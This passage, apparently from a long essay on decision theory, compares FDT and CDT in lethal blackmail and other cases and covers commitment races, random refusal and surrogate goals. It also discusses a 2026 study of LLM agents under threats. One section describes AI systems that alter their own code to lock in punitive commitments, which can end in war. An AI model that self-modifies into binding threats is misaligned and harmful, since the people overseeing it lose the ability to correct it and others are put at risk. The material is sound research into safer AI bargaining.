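| 67% | $330,000 | $670 | 33% | 50% |
| 99% | $10,000 | $990 | 1% | 74% |
| 99.95% | $500 | $1,000 | 0.05% | 75% |

The table assumes equal accuracy about both kinds of person and values death at $1,000,000.

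People don't seem to be much better at predicting choices than at spotting lies. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, had students chat in groups of three and then play an unannounced prisoner's dilemma. The students could not reliably tell who would defect. Schniter and Shields (2024), in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, had people judge strangers' likely choices in such a game, some of them from short videos. These predictions beat chance, but that is still far from 99.9% accuracy.

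*When to take one box, when to take two* also describes an experiment in which the psychologists Shafir and Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice in a Newcomb problem. No such program existed, but when Shafir and Tversky looked back at the participants' earlier answers, they found a simple rule that would have been right about 70% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because they chose the rule using the same answers they tested it on.

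All these studies involve strangers. A blackmailer who had known her victim for twenty years would presumably predict more accurately, but nobody has shown that she would be right 999 times in 1,000 about a choice the victim had never faced. The same paper argues that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating a person's thoughts, which present technology cannot do. Yudkowsky and Soares note that computer programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict. Someone with an exact copy of a program might be able to run it on the blackmail letter and see what it does.

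### What one's own death is worth

The threshold depends on *D*, and people disagree about what kind of quantity *D* is. Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as an ordinary finite loss, equivalent to $1,000,000 both for the hitchhiker in the desert and for the man who meets Death in Damascus. That figure is illustrative, and it is low by official standards. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. At that value, refusing to pay $1,000 is the better policy only if the blackmailer's predictions are wrong less than about once in 14,200 times.

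This official figure reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks. Someone who would spend $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death values her life at $14.2 million in this sense, but she would not agree to die tomorrow for that amount. So the figure suits Fiona's choice of a policy, which exposes her to a small risk, much better than her choice once she has the letter in her hand. This is no problem for Fiona, because FDT has her compare policies even then, but a critic who thinks she should judge the act by itself will say that she is using the wrong figure.

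Refusing can be rational against an imperfect predictor only if death is finitely bad. If death is infinitely bad, the threshold is zero, and Fiona should pay whenever there is any chance that the blackmailer has made a mistake, which in practice means always. But she also could not justify driving to a shop to save $1,000. Because everything she might do carries some risk of death, every option would have an expected utility of negative infinity, and she could not rank them. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude this problem at the start by assuming that utilities are bounded in a way that keeps every expected value finite.

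A more workable version puts survival first and uses money only to break ties. Such an agent pays to lift the curse, because only a policy of refusing carries a risk of death. With the bear, however, she adopts a policy of standing still if the emperor is right more than 57% of the time. So putting survival above everything else does not always mean giving in to threats.

Although death ends every future benefit, the loss need not be infinite. The rest of an agent's life can be worth a large finite amount or, for someone with only days to live, a small one. If a dying woman puts the loss at $20,000, refusing to pay $1,000 is the better policy for her once the blackmailer predicts correctly more than about 95% of the time. A mother of young children may put the loss far above $14.2 million because of what her death would do to them, so refusal is her better policy only if the blackmailer is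 correspondingly more accurate.

Her values can also make complying worse. Suppose the blackmailer wants her to betray a friend, and she thinks this would be as bad as a 40% risk of her own death. Refusing is then the better policy if the predictor is right more than 71% of the time. She would still rather betray her friend than die, so if the threat came anyway, she would refuse and die only because her policy required it.

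In the case that began the dispute, the demand is only $1,000, so a human blackmailer would have to be implausibly accurate for refusal to be the better policy. The theory therefore implies that Fiona should pay in many lethal cases, including nearly any in which an ordinary criminal credibly threatens to kill her over a sum she can afford. Carl and Eve would also pay. Fiona chooses differently from them when the predictor is extraordinarily good, or when giving in would be nearly as bad for her as dying.

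## Whether doing better shows that a theory is right

If a blackmailer predicts people accurately enough, those who refuse to pay lose less on average than those who pay. For Yudkowsky and Soares, results like this are the main reason to accept functional decision theory (FDT). They suggest that anyone with a beloved daughter should be glad to hear that she follows FDT, because its followers get more of what they want. They think it would be strange if a different theory were correct and parents had to hide its textbooks to keep their children from reading them and doing worse.

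Gauthier argued similarly in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he counted a disposition to choose as rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other disposition. Philosophers call this the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, after the question that people who leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem can ask those who take both boxes.

### Doing better at what

Suppose a blackmailer considers cursing 10,000 Carls, who follow CDT, and 10,000 Fionas, who follow FDT. She demands $1,000, and death is as bad as losing $1,000,000. She misjudges one person in each group. She sends letters to 9,999 Carls, who all pay, and spares one whom she wrongly expects to refuse. She sends a letter to only one Fiona, who refuses and dies.

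| | Carls (CDT) | Fionas (FDT) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to each person who gets a letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average loss across all 10,000 | $999.90 | $100 |

The Carls do a thousand times better by the first measure, and the Fionas do about ten times better by the second. Schwarz describes the first as comparing agents who face the same decision, while the second also counts how rarely some agents face it. He agrees that it makes sense to count this, at least where it results from the agent's own dispositions. But he thinks a better test of a theory is how well its followers do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. Selfish CDT agents generally win on that test. He admits he can't prove his test is the better one.

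A reader of his blog replied that the situations in which CDT does better are much less likely, so FDT still does better overall. This is true of the figures above, where only one Fiona gets a letter. But weighting situations by how often they occur already means choosing the second measure.

Schwarz also describes a lifetime measure, under which the best decision rule is the one an engineer should give an agent to maximize its utility over its life. Which rule that is depends on where the agent will live. If the government fined every known follower of FDT $1,000, the average Fiona would lose $1,100 and the average Carl would still lose $999.90, so the engineer should build Carls. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill adds that the best agent to build would not strictly follow any of these theories. Nobody has the time or brainpower to calculate expected utilities at every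 moment, so a sensible engineer would install rules of thumb.

MacAskill also doubts that the daughter example supports FDT. If he didn't know what a long-dead predictor had put in the boxes, he would hope that his daughter followed EDT or FDT. If he knew and she didn't, he would hope that she followed CDT and took both boxes. Similarly, with blackmail, parents might well want a daughter who refuses to pay, but if they learned that the letter about the curse had already reached her, they would surely hope that she would pay, as Carl does.

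### Acts and the people who perform them

MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear what they are evaluating. Moral philosophers call the thing being evaluated the "evaluative focal point", which might be an act, a character, a motive or a set of rules. Philosophers can evaluate an act directly, by its consequences, or indirectly, as some rule-consequentialists do when they choose the rules with the best consequences and call an act right if it follows them.

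CDT and EDT judge acts directly. MacAskill says that Yudkowsky and Soares usually seem to ask which decision procedure would serve an agent best over a lifetime, and then judge acts by whether they conform to it. If so, he finds it odd to present FDT as a rival to CDT and EDT, since it answers a different question.

MacAskill prefers what he calls global CDT, which applies the causal standard to everything, so that the right act and the right character are each the one with the best expected effects. Under global CDT, it can be right to be a person who refuses blackmail and wrong to refuse it. He doesn't like the phrase "rational irrationality" for this, because it is the disposition that is rational and the act that is irrational, and no single thing is both.

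In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) defends the other side by comparing decision theory to medical research. A pharmacologist varies the treatment and observes the disease, and a decision theorist who wants to know what succeeds must also decide what to vary. If she varies the act and holds fixed everything it cannot influence, she finds that paying is better once the letter has arrived. But refusers lose less if she instead varies the agent's decision theory and lets the blackmailer predict each agent accurately.

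Greene recommends varying the theory. False beliefs, weak abilities and bad luck can all keep people from getting what they want, but it seems odd for their rationality to do so too. So if everyone had the same goals, beliefs, abilities and luck, we might expect the most rational people to do best. This idea is appealing, but it averages out luck, and the critics are asking about the one Fiona who gets a letter. She has had extraordinarily bad luck and still has to decide what to do.

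Greene's test also supports only some of what FDT recommends. The experiment has to start when the agent could first adopt a decision theory, because only later events can be effects of adopting it. If the prediction came before the agent was born, Greene thinks we would be testing whatever produced the agent. In Bomb, the predictor is long dead. In MIRI's example of the wealthy AI system, the researcher already has a copy of the system's code before the system gets a chance to change. Adopting FDT after the prediction or the copying would not benefit these agents, yet under FDT they should still take the box with the bomb and refuse the researcher's demand.

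*Decision Theory Anti-realism*, a blog post, denies that there is any well-defined fact about which theory is better, and compares the dispute to arguing about the best programming language. This claim is stronger than it needs to be, since both of Greene's experiments have definite results. The two sides mostly agree on those results but disagree about which one shows what it is rational to do.

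### Procreation

In blackmail, Fiona at least receives fewer letters because of how she decides. Schwarz uses his case Procreation to argue that FDT can make its followers worse off without any such benefit.

A man is wondering whether to have a child. He knows that having one would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He greatly values existing, even if he is miserable.

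Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to him, a miserable life as a parent 60, and never having existed 0. He thinks there is a 50% chance that his father faced this choice as a follower of FDT. If the son follows CDT, he compares 100 with 60 and stays childless. If he follows FDT, he has to imagine that FDT recommends childlessness, in which case there is a 50% chance that his father took the advice and had no son. Childlessness is then worth

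0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50,

which is less than 60. He has a child and is miserable.

The son gains nothing from his own disposition here, because his father made no prediction about him. A son who follows CDT is just as certain to exist and has a happier life. Schwarz concludes that FDT takes into account whatever depends on FDT itself, beyond the consequences of the agent's own dispositions. He sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT's followers do better in this case.

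Some of Schwarz's readers think the story is impossible. They argue that the father would have had a reason to procreate only if his own existence had depended in the same way on *his* father, and so on back through the generations. The first man in the line had no such reason, so he would have had no descendants. Schwarz answers that the son needs only some reason to believe that his father faced the same choice, even if that belief is mistaken.

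Another reader objects that the two men face different problems, because childlessness leads to a good life for a follower of CDT but to no life for a follower of FDT. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, part of a long exchange between a critic and a defender of FDT, discusses whether the case is unfair and calls it obvious that being rational sometimes won't benefit you if someone has rigged the world against rational people.

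Defenders have proposed a version in which the father followed the same theory as his son. Sons who follow CDT then tend not to exist, because their fathers stayed childless, while sons who follow FDT exist and are miserable. This reverses the ranking, but it does so by comparing sons whose fathers followed different theories. A man choosing a theory today cannot choose which one his father followed, so on Greene's test the new version gives him no reason to prefer FDT.

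### Fair and unfair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that every theory does badly in some problems. They imagine an "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers pick whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could reward these people and punish everyone else, but this would hardly show that their theory was right. So Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to what they call fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in that dilemma. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival.

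Greene similarly calls a problem "theory-intensional" if the conditions for reward or punishment essentially refer to the decision theory the agent follows, and "theory-extensional" if they don't. Greene sets aside theory-intensional problems. If a demon kills everyone who follows CDT, that is no evidence against CDT, just as a flu treatment is no less effective because somebody poisons everyone who takes it.

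The lethal blackmail case passes Greene's test. The blackmailer wants $1,000 and cares only whether her target will pay. She leaves a stubborn follower of CDT alone if she expects him to refuse, and she would send letters to followers of FDT if they tended to pay. If she instead spared followers of FDT because she admired the theory, their good fortune would be no evidence for FDT, just as the government's fine was no evidence against it.

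It is less clear whether blackmail passes the test that Yudkowsky and Soares set. Schwarz points out that the answer varies with the meaning of "depends". Supporters of EDT can read it evidentially, and EDT will then often do best. Supporters of CDT can say that the problem isn't fair, because the loss of someone holding a letter depends partly on the blackmailer's decision to send it, which she can no longer control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which followers of FDT do better in the long run in many fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to FDT. MacAskill makes the related complaint that each theory's supporters already believe their own choice has the highest expected utility, because they disagree about how to calculate it.

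The dispute resumed in June 2026 with *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger says that following FDT would lower his utility in the actual world, because academic philosophers would think him silly and he would miss the fun of arguing against it. He also imagines a government that tortures people who believe the theory, and a predictor who puts $1 million in a box for anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If these cases seem unfair, he says, then so is Newcomb's problem, which also ties a person's payoff to her judgment about a decision.

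Defenders replied that one can invent a world that punishes the followers of any theory. They are right about the philosophers and the torturers, and Yudkowsky and Soares had already excluded the third case in 2017. In that case, the predictor rewards people for what they would do in a different problem, so nothing they do with the box in front of them could earn the million. It is reasonable to exclude that case and still judge theories by Newcomb's problem and blackmail, where the prediction is about the choice the agent faces.

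The blogger also claims that EDT gets its followers more utility than FDT in the smoking lesion case, because they are less likely to smoke and so have better health on average. This seems to be a mistake. Suppose a tenth of each theory's followers have the lesion, which gives them a 99% chance of cancer, while everyone else has a 1% chance. The cancer rate is then

0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 10.8%

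among followers of both theories. The followers of EDT have simply given up smoking for nothing. Nonsmokers are healthier than smokers in a mixed population, but a person with the lesion does not lose it by adopting EDT.

A reader of Schwarz's blog proposed a more troublesome case, which Schwarz restated. On Monday, Alice gives Fred $20. On Friday she asks for $9 back, but she can't make him pay. Before Monday she had read the FDT paper and worked out whether Fred should return the money according to FDT. The answer was yes, which amused her so much that she gave him $20 instead of the $10 she would have given him otherwise. If Fred follows FDT, he compares ending up with $11 to ending up with $10 and returns the $9, whereas if he follows CDT, he keeps the whole $20.

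Alice doesn't need to know which theory Fred follows, and she treats every Fred alike. So the case appears to pass Greene's test, yet following FDT costs Fred $9. The case works like Procreation, with Alice in the father's place, because her generosity depends on what FDT recommends and not on anything about the particular Fred she meets.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar difficulty in a footnote. In their example, someone owns a copy of Fiona and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, while Carl might win. They think it would be fairer to compare her result with Carl's when the copy is of Carl, but they don't know how to construct such counterparts in general.

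If Alice had consulted a book on CDT, she would have learned that Fred should keep the $9, and she would have given him only $10. A Fred who follows CDT would have ended up with $10, while a Fred who follows FDT gets $11 when the book is about FDT. So FDT does better by a dollar only if we compare the two theories on different problems.

### Kagan's objection

Even if everyone agreed that followers of FDT do best, it would not follow that the theory is true. Gauthier's original argument had a similar gap. He started from the ordinary Self-interest Theory and argued that people would be better off believing his own theory, which judges acts by the dispositions behind them. On the ordinary theory, people should therefore believe his, and from this he concluded that his was true.

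In a letter to Parfit, the philosopher Shelly Kagan pointed out that the two theories contradict each other. If the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, and if the ordinary theory is false, we have no reason to follow its advice about what to believe. Either way, the advice does not support Gauthier's theory.

Gauthier later stopped using the ordinary theory as a premise and argued directly that people would do better if they accepted his own theory. Parfit answered that this gives people a reason to want to believe the theory, but is not evidence that it is true. For example, a demon might reward people for believing that an act is rational only if the agent is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. Gauthier had accepted that such rewarded beliefs could be false. Different people might also benefit from contradictory beliefs about rationality, which cannot all be true.

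Kagan's objection also applies to part of the case for FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a correct theory to recommend its own use, and they criticize CDT because it recommends that agents who can change themselves stop following it in future problems. If they meant this recommendation as evidence for FDT, Kagan's reply would be decisive. CDT doesn't recommend adopting FDT anyway, because under CDT an agent should keep using CDT in any problem already under way.

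Critics of causal decision theory (CDT) can treat its advice as a sign that the theory is flawed. Some causal decision theorists are untroubled by the advice and accept that what is rational can change over time. Parfit takes a similar view of the Self-interest Theory.

The direct argument from success relies on a different premise, that being rational means deciding in whatever way gets agents the most of what they want. Parfit's demon rewards a belief about rationality whatever the believer does, so his problem is unfair and does not refute this premise. But critics deny the premise itself. According to the 2026 post, supporters of FDT need an argument against distinguishing useful dispositions from rational ones, and FDT's success doesn't supply one.

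Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit oneself to something, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if one had. This is close to Gauthier's principle about intentions, which Kavka and Lewis rejected. Refusers lose $100 on average instead of $999.90, but that gives anyone who rejected the principle little reason to accept it now.

### Pride in place of a new theory

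Another way to be safe from blackmail is to keep CDT and change what the agent wants. If Donald is so proud that he would rather ruin himself along with Stormy than submit to her, refusing has the consequences he prefers. Stormy can predict this, so she doesn't blackmail him. Similarly, prisoners who care about each other's sentences as much as their own will cooperate without FDT. Schwarz says if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others.

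Schwarz uses this to answer the idea that evolution should have favoured people who reason as FDT recommends. Evolution could have given them pride and affection instead. He recommends two books that give this account, Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions*. The economist Robert Frank similarly argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as anger can make people's commitments believable.

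How much pride the agent needs in order to refuse depends on the threat. If a blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens a loss of $1,500, she only has to value not giving in at a little over $500. If the threatened loss is $1,000,000, she has to value it at more than $999,000. If the threat is death, she must prefer dying to paying $1,000, which goes well beyond ordinary pride.

If the blackmailer could recognise CDT agents with fierce pride, 10,000 of them would do exactly as well as the 10,000 Fionas. One of them would get a letter and die, and the average loss would be $100. So even if success is the right standard, the blackmail case doesn't favour FDT over CDT combined with fierce pride.

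The two designs get different results in other cases. Suppose one blackmailer in 100 sends letters to everybody and the rest predict perfectly. Proud agents still refuse, and lose $10,000 on average. Fiona takes the indiscriminate blackmailers into account, adopts a policy of paying, and loses $1,000. She also does better in Newcomb's problem, where the proud agent still takes both boxes. Schwarz isn't worried about that because such situations practically never arise, though they could be more common for computer programs.

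A defender of FDT who commented on Schwarz's blog regards the appeal to pride as cheating. He compares decision problems to the tests that programmers run on their code. The problem specifies what the agent wants, and the theory has to find the best way of getting it. If we may add new desires whenever a theory gives poor results, he argues, we can no longer tell goals from strategies, and we have no standard for judging theories. But Schwarz was answering the suggestion that evolution or an engineer would have to produce agents who reason like Fiona, and for that purpose it is legitimate to change what the agent wants. The objection would be a good one if he were claiming that CDT does well in the original problem.

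Whether the proud agent makes herself worse off by refusing and dying depends on what "worse off" means. If it means getting less of what she now wants, she doesn't, because she wants above all not to give in. But if it means having a worse life, she plainly does, since she could have paid $1,000 and lived for many more years.

An engineer has to judge an agent by a standard that doesn't change when he changes the agent. Otherwise he could get a perfect score by building something that enjoyed being robbed. If he installed pride to protect the agent's life and money, he must count her death as a loss of $1,000,000, just as he would count Fiona's.

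## What happens when the threatener is committed too

Refusing protects Fiona because the blackmailer adapts to what she expects Fiona to do. But a blackmailer who understood this could stop adapting and commit to cursing everybody, leaving her victims to adapt to her.

### Threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined people who cannot deceive each other and who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. One of them would benefit from becoming a threat-fulfiller, like the bomber in Your Fatal Threat, because the others would believe her threats and give in. She might use this power only to defend herself, but Parfit thought she would be tempted to go further. If a joint project needed her help, she could demand the largest share of the proceeds, and she could enslave everyone else as the bomber hoped to enslave his companion.

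Parfit's answer was to become a threat-ignorer. The threat-fulfiller he describes is reckless only about carrying out threats. She makes a threat only when she expects to gain by it, so she leaves known threat-ignorers alone. The two can coexist until she makes a mistake, as the bomber did.

They are in much more danger if the blackmailer has also committed herself to making threats whatever the target is like. In the table, the blackmailer's result is listed first, and the curse counts as a loss of $1,000,000 for each woman.

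| | Target would pay | Target would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer threatens only people who would pay | +$1,000, −$1,000 | $0, $0 |
| Blackmailer threatens everybody and carries it out | +$1,000, −$1,000 | −$1,000,000, −$1,000,000 |

The target does best to refuse a blackmailer who adapts to her policy, but to pay one whose policy is fixed. So the blackmailer and her target each do best by fixing their own policy while the other adapts. If both fix their policies, both die. There is no reason in the payoffs why the blackmailer should be the one to adapt.

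Functional decision theory (FDT) does not settle this. Fiona pays a blackmailer who curses every house without predicting anybody, so blackmailers have a reason to become that kind of blackmailer. A defender can answer that Fiona should consider why the blackmailer stopped predicting individuals. If the blackmailer stopped because she expected people in general to pay, her decision still depended on a prediction about people like Fiona, and Fiona should refuse. Fiona would still pay a blackmailer whose policy never depended on such a prediction.

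This is a reasonable answer if she can tell the two apart. But targets resolve to refuse calculating brutes because they expect this to deter blackmailers, and a blackmailer can also reason from an earlier point and resolve not to be deterred.

### Racing to commit first

If the side that adapts loses, each side wants to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this can push agents into committing too early. He is writing about agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their present situation came about. He says such agents are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and also cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputations.

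Kokotajlo defines committing "first" by how little an agent knows when she commits, not by the clock. An agent like this yields to whatever commitments she has learned about by the time she chooses, so she can gain by committing before she has learned much about the others. All of them would do better if they studied each other before committing, but each gains by committing while she knows less. Two agents who commit in ignorance of each other may lock in a disaster, like two drivers who both throw out their steering wheels.

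In an example from Kokotajlo, two AI systems think about game theory for a while, and each then modifies itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

Both solutions are respectable accounts of a fair split. Nash's maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose the first system can get any amount *x* between 5 and 10, the second then gets 20 − 2*x*, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash solution gives them 5 and 10, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them about 6.67 each. If the second system insists on 10 and the first on 6.67, no deal satisfies both, though neither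 asks for more than it considers fair.

Brutal threats and costly fights may be fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo argues that an AI system could make a devastating commitment just by altering its code, and could more easily convince others that it had done so. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she had been able to bind herself to the threat. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, and his argument is weaker for agents who care about more than consequences, as most people do.

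The obvious remedies tend to restart the race to commit first. An agent could promise to withdraw any commitment that turned out to conflict with someone else's, but others would then know they could safely demand more. A waiting period before commitments become binding would give both sides a chance to back out, but each would wait for the other to do it.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, originally argued that a superintelligent AI could avoid being influenced by others if it didn't simulate them until it had committed itself. Within days its writer reported a potentially fatal flaw. The post now claims only that the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into a disaster.

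### Refusing at random

A target need not refuse every threat to make threatening her unprofitable. Suppose a successful threat gains the threatener *c*, and carrying out a failed one costs her *k*. If the target pays with probability *q*, making the threat is worth

*qc* − (1 − *q*)*k*

to the threatener. This is negative when

*q* < *k* / (*c* + *k*).

In the lethal blackmail case, *c* is $1,000 and *k* is the blackmailer's own death, which she might count as a $1,000,000 loss. The threat becomes unprofitable once the target refuses more than about 0.1% of the time. If the target refuses 0.2% of the time, the blackmailer can expect to lose about $1,000 on each letter she sends.

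The advantage over constant refusal appears when a threat comes anyway. A target who always refuses then dies. One who refuses 0.2% of the time has an expected loss of

0.998 × $1,000 + 0.002 × $1,000,000 = $2,998.

Suppose some threateners threaten everybody, while the rest know the target's policy and threaten her only if they expect to gain. Her average losses are then roughly as follows.

| Share who threaten everybody | Always pay | Always refuse | Refuse 0.2% of the time |
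|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $3 |
| 1% | $1,000 | $10,000 | $30 |
| 10% | $1,000 | $100,000 | $300 |
| 50% | $1,000 | $500,000 | $1,499 |

Random refusal stays better than giving in until about a third of threateners are indiscriminate, while constant refusal stays better only until one in a thousand are. The strict thresholds for refusal given earlier therefore depend partly on limiting the target to two policies.

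The main practical weakness of the idea is that the blackmailer has to know how often the target refuses. A person who refuses 0.2% of the time looks almost the same as one who always gives in. To rule out a 0.2% refusal rate with 95% confidence, an observer would need to see about 1,500 threats in a row succeed. A computer program could perhaps reveal its refusal rate by letting others read its code. A human target would have to refuse much more often for anyone to notice, and she might die each time she refused.

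The blackmailer must also be unable to predict the outcome of any particular draw. If she can, she sends the letter only when the target will pay, and the target gains almost nothing by randomizing.

The required rate depends heavily on *k*. If carrying out the threat would cost the threatener only $100, a $1,000 demand would still be profitable unless the target refused about 91% of the time. A low rate of random refusal is enough only against threats that would ruin the threatener if carried out.

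It also doesn't remove the problem of the letter. About once in 500 letters, the draw comes out "refuse", and Fiona has to die even though she could still pay $1,000. The arguments over whether she should then refuse are the same as before.

Random refusal can also help when two agents disagree about what is fair. In the example with the two AI systems, the first could accept the second's demand for 10 with a probability just under two-thirds. The second would then expect slightly less than 6.67, so it would gain nothing by demanding more than the first considers fair. Instead of never reaching a deal, they would reach one nearly two-thirds of the time.

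Threateners can use chance in the same way. In *Optimal Deterrence*, Brams and Kilgour model nuclear deterrence on Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In related work, they consider a player whose opponent has struck first. She can restore mutual deterrence by threatening to move, with a probability above a certain threshold, to the worst outcome for both sides. Making this threat leaves her worse off for a while, but her opponent's rational response is to back down. In *Optimal Threats* (1987), the players choose how aggressive to be, and the less aggressive one can retaliate.

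The calculation behind a simple deterrent threat mirrors the target's. If an attacker would gain *g* from an unanswered attack and lose *L* from an answered one, retaliation deters him when its probability is above *g* / (*g* + *L*). Terrible weapons make *L* large, so a nation that has them may need only a small chance of using them. The player in Brams and Kilgour's game is defending herself, but a blackmailer can use the same method.

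Suppose the blackmailer's curse has only a 0.2% chance of killing the two women. The target still has reason to pay, since avoiding that risk is worth $2,000 to her. A refused threat now costs the blackmailer only $2,000 on average, so the target has to refuse more than a third of the time to make blackmail unprofitable. But if she refuses 40% of the time, each letter carries a 0.08% risk of death, lower than the 0.2% she faced when she rarely refused a curse that was certain to kill.

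### Telling threats from offers

Anyone who refuses threats has to know which demands are threats. A baker withholds bread from customers who don't pay, but nobody should refuse his demand on principle. *Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes extortion from bargaining by the incentives each creates. Giving in to extortion encourages other people to extort from you, whereas a successful bargain doesn't encourage anyone to harm you.

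Parfit, like Schelling, separates threats from warnings. On his definition, carrying out a threat must be worse for both people. This covers the blackmailer, but also a business partner who will walk out unless she gets the largest share, since both partners lose if she leaves. A refuser who relied on this definition would turn down many deals that were better than no deal.

A common fix is to compare each outcome with what would have happened if the two people had never dealt with each other. When a buyer and a seller fail to agree, they are roughly where they would have been anyway. A blackmailer threatens to leave the target worse off than if they had never met, even though carrying out the threat would leave the blackmailer worse off too. This test fits the purpose of refusing, because the target wants blackmailers to stay away and usually wants sellers to come.

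The no-interaction baseline is less helpful when people are already involved with each other. If workers carry out a threat to strike, their employer is no worse off than if he had never hired them, but much worse off than in an ordinary week. Gauthier's two farmers have shared a lane for years, and it is hard to say what their lives would be like if they had never dealt with each other.

It also gives answers that many people reject. A commenter in *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, an online discussion, thinks it is extortion to sell food to families so poor that one ought to give it to them, even though they would have had no food without the seller. But the commenter thinks a wife who really wants a divorce may let her husband pay her to be faithful. The commenter therefore suggests that the baseline is how people expect others to behave, or how they ought to behave. This seems closer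 to what most people mean by extortion, but it makes the policy depend on moral judgments that the two sides may not share. A disagreement of that kind led Kokotajlo's two AI systems into war.

Threateners can exploit any definition of a threat that requires carrying it out to leave the threatener worse off. If a blackmailer came to enjoy killing enough to make up for her own losses, her threat would count as a warning, and refusing would no longer make the blackmail unprofitable. MacIntosh's leaders changed their desires in a similar way so that they would want to retaliate. The target could refuse anyone who had acquired the taste for killing as a way to get paid, but she would have to know the person's history.

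Some robbers would profit by carrying out their threats, so they don't need to commit themselves to doing so. Suppose robbers can kill a farmer and take all his wheat at little risk, and they offer to spare him for half of it. Their offer counts as a threat under the no-interaction test, because it leaves him worse off than if they had never come. But refusing would not deter them, so he should hand over the half, even if he has a policy of refusing threats that the threatener would lose by carrying out. That policy only protects people from threateners who need their cooperation.

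### Making an executed threat less harmful

Another approach is to reduce the damage when threats fail. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann introduced the term "surrogate goal" in a blog post the following year.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates surrogate goals with the example of Bob, whose AI agent makes decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could instruct his agent to treat Alice burning $100 as just as bad as the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This costs her the same and is equally likely to work, but if the agent refuses and she carries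 out the threat, Bob is unharmed.

The surrogate threat must be harmless to Bob and no more burdensome for Alice than the original, and Alice must believe that the agent cares about it. Unlike a policy of refusal, the arrangement doesn't make Alice worse off, so she has less reason to resist it. Bob also doesn't have to work out who has the stronger bargaining position, as he would if he offered Alice a fixed sum to leave him alone. But if the agent minds both threats equally, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. To give her one, Bob could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, though this might hurt him if Alice failed to notice the surrogate goal.

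In the lethal blackmail case, Fiona could appoint an agent who would mind the blackmailer burning $1,000,000 of her own money as much as casting the curse. If the blackmailer threatened to burn the money and the agent refused to pay, the blackmailer would be poorer but both women would live. Fiona could hardly do this without an agent, because she would know that burning the money did her no harm.

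Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could act as such agents. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate version. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. It threatens to spread rumours about him or, in the surrogate version, to burn as much money as the rumours would have cost. They checked whether a model gave in to the surrogate threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

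Simply instructing the models to adopt the goal worked poorly, but a method using three separate prompts worked much better. The model first checked whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote that threat as the ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten version in a fresh context. That context didn't include the fact that the real threat was harmless, so this couldn't influence the response. Training a model on examples worked about as well as the three-step method but had more side effects. In other scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, the trained models' behaviour shifted by about 9%, compared with 1% to 5% under the three-step method.

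The researchers tested old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Some tended never to give in to threats, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones, so the researchers had to adjust the models' instructions before they could measure anything. The experiment did not test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat.

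Surrogate goals are a special case of what Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer called "safe Pareto improvements" in 2022. These are changes to the way people bargain that leave everyone at least as well off, and someone better off, however they would otherwise have bargained. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two sides about to fight over a territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

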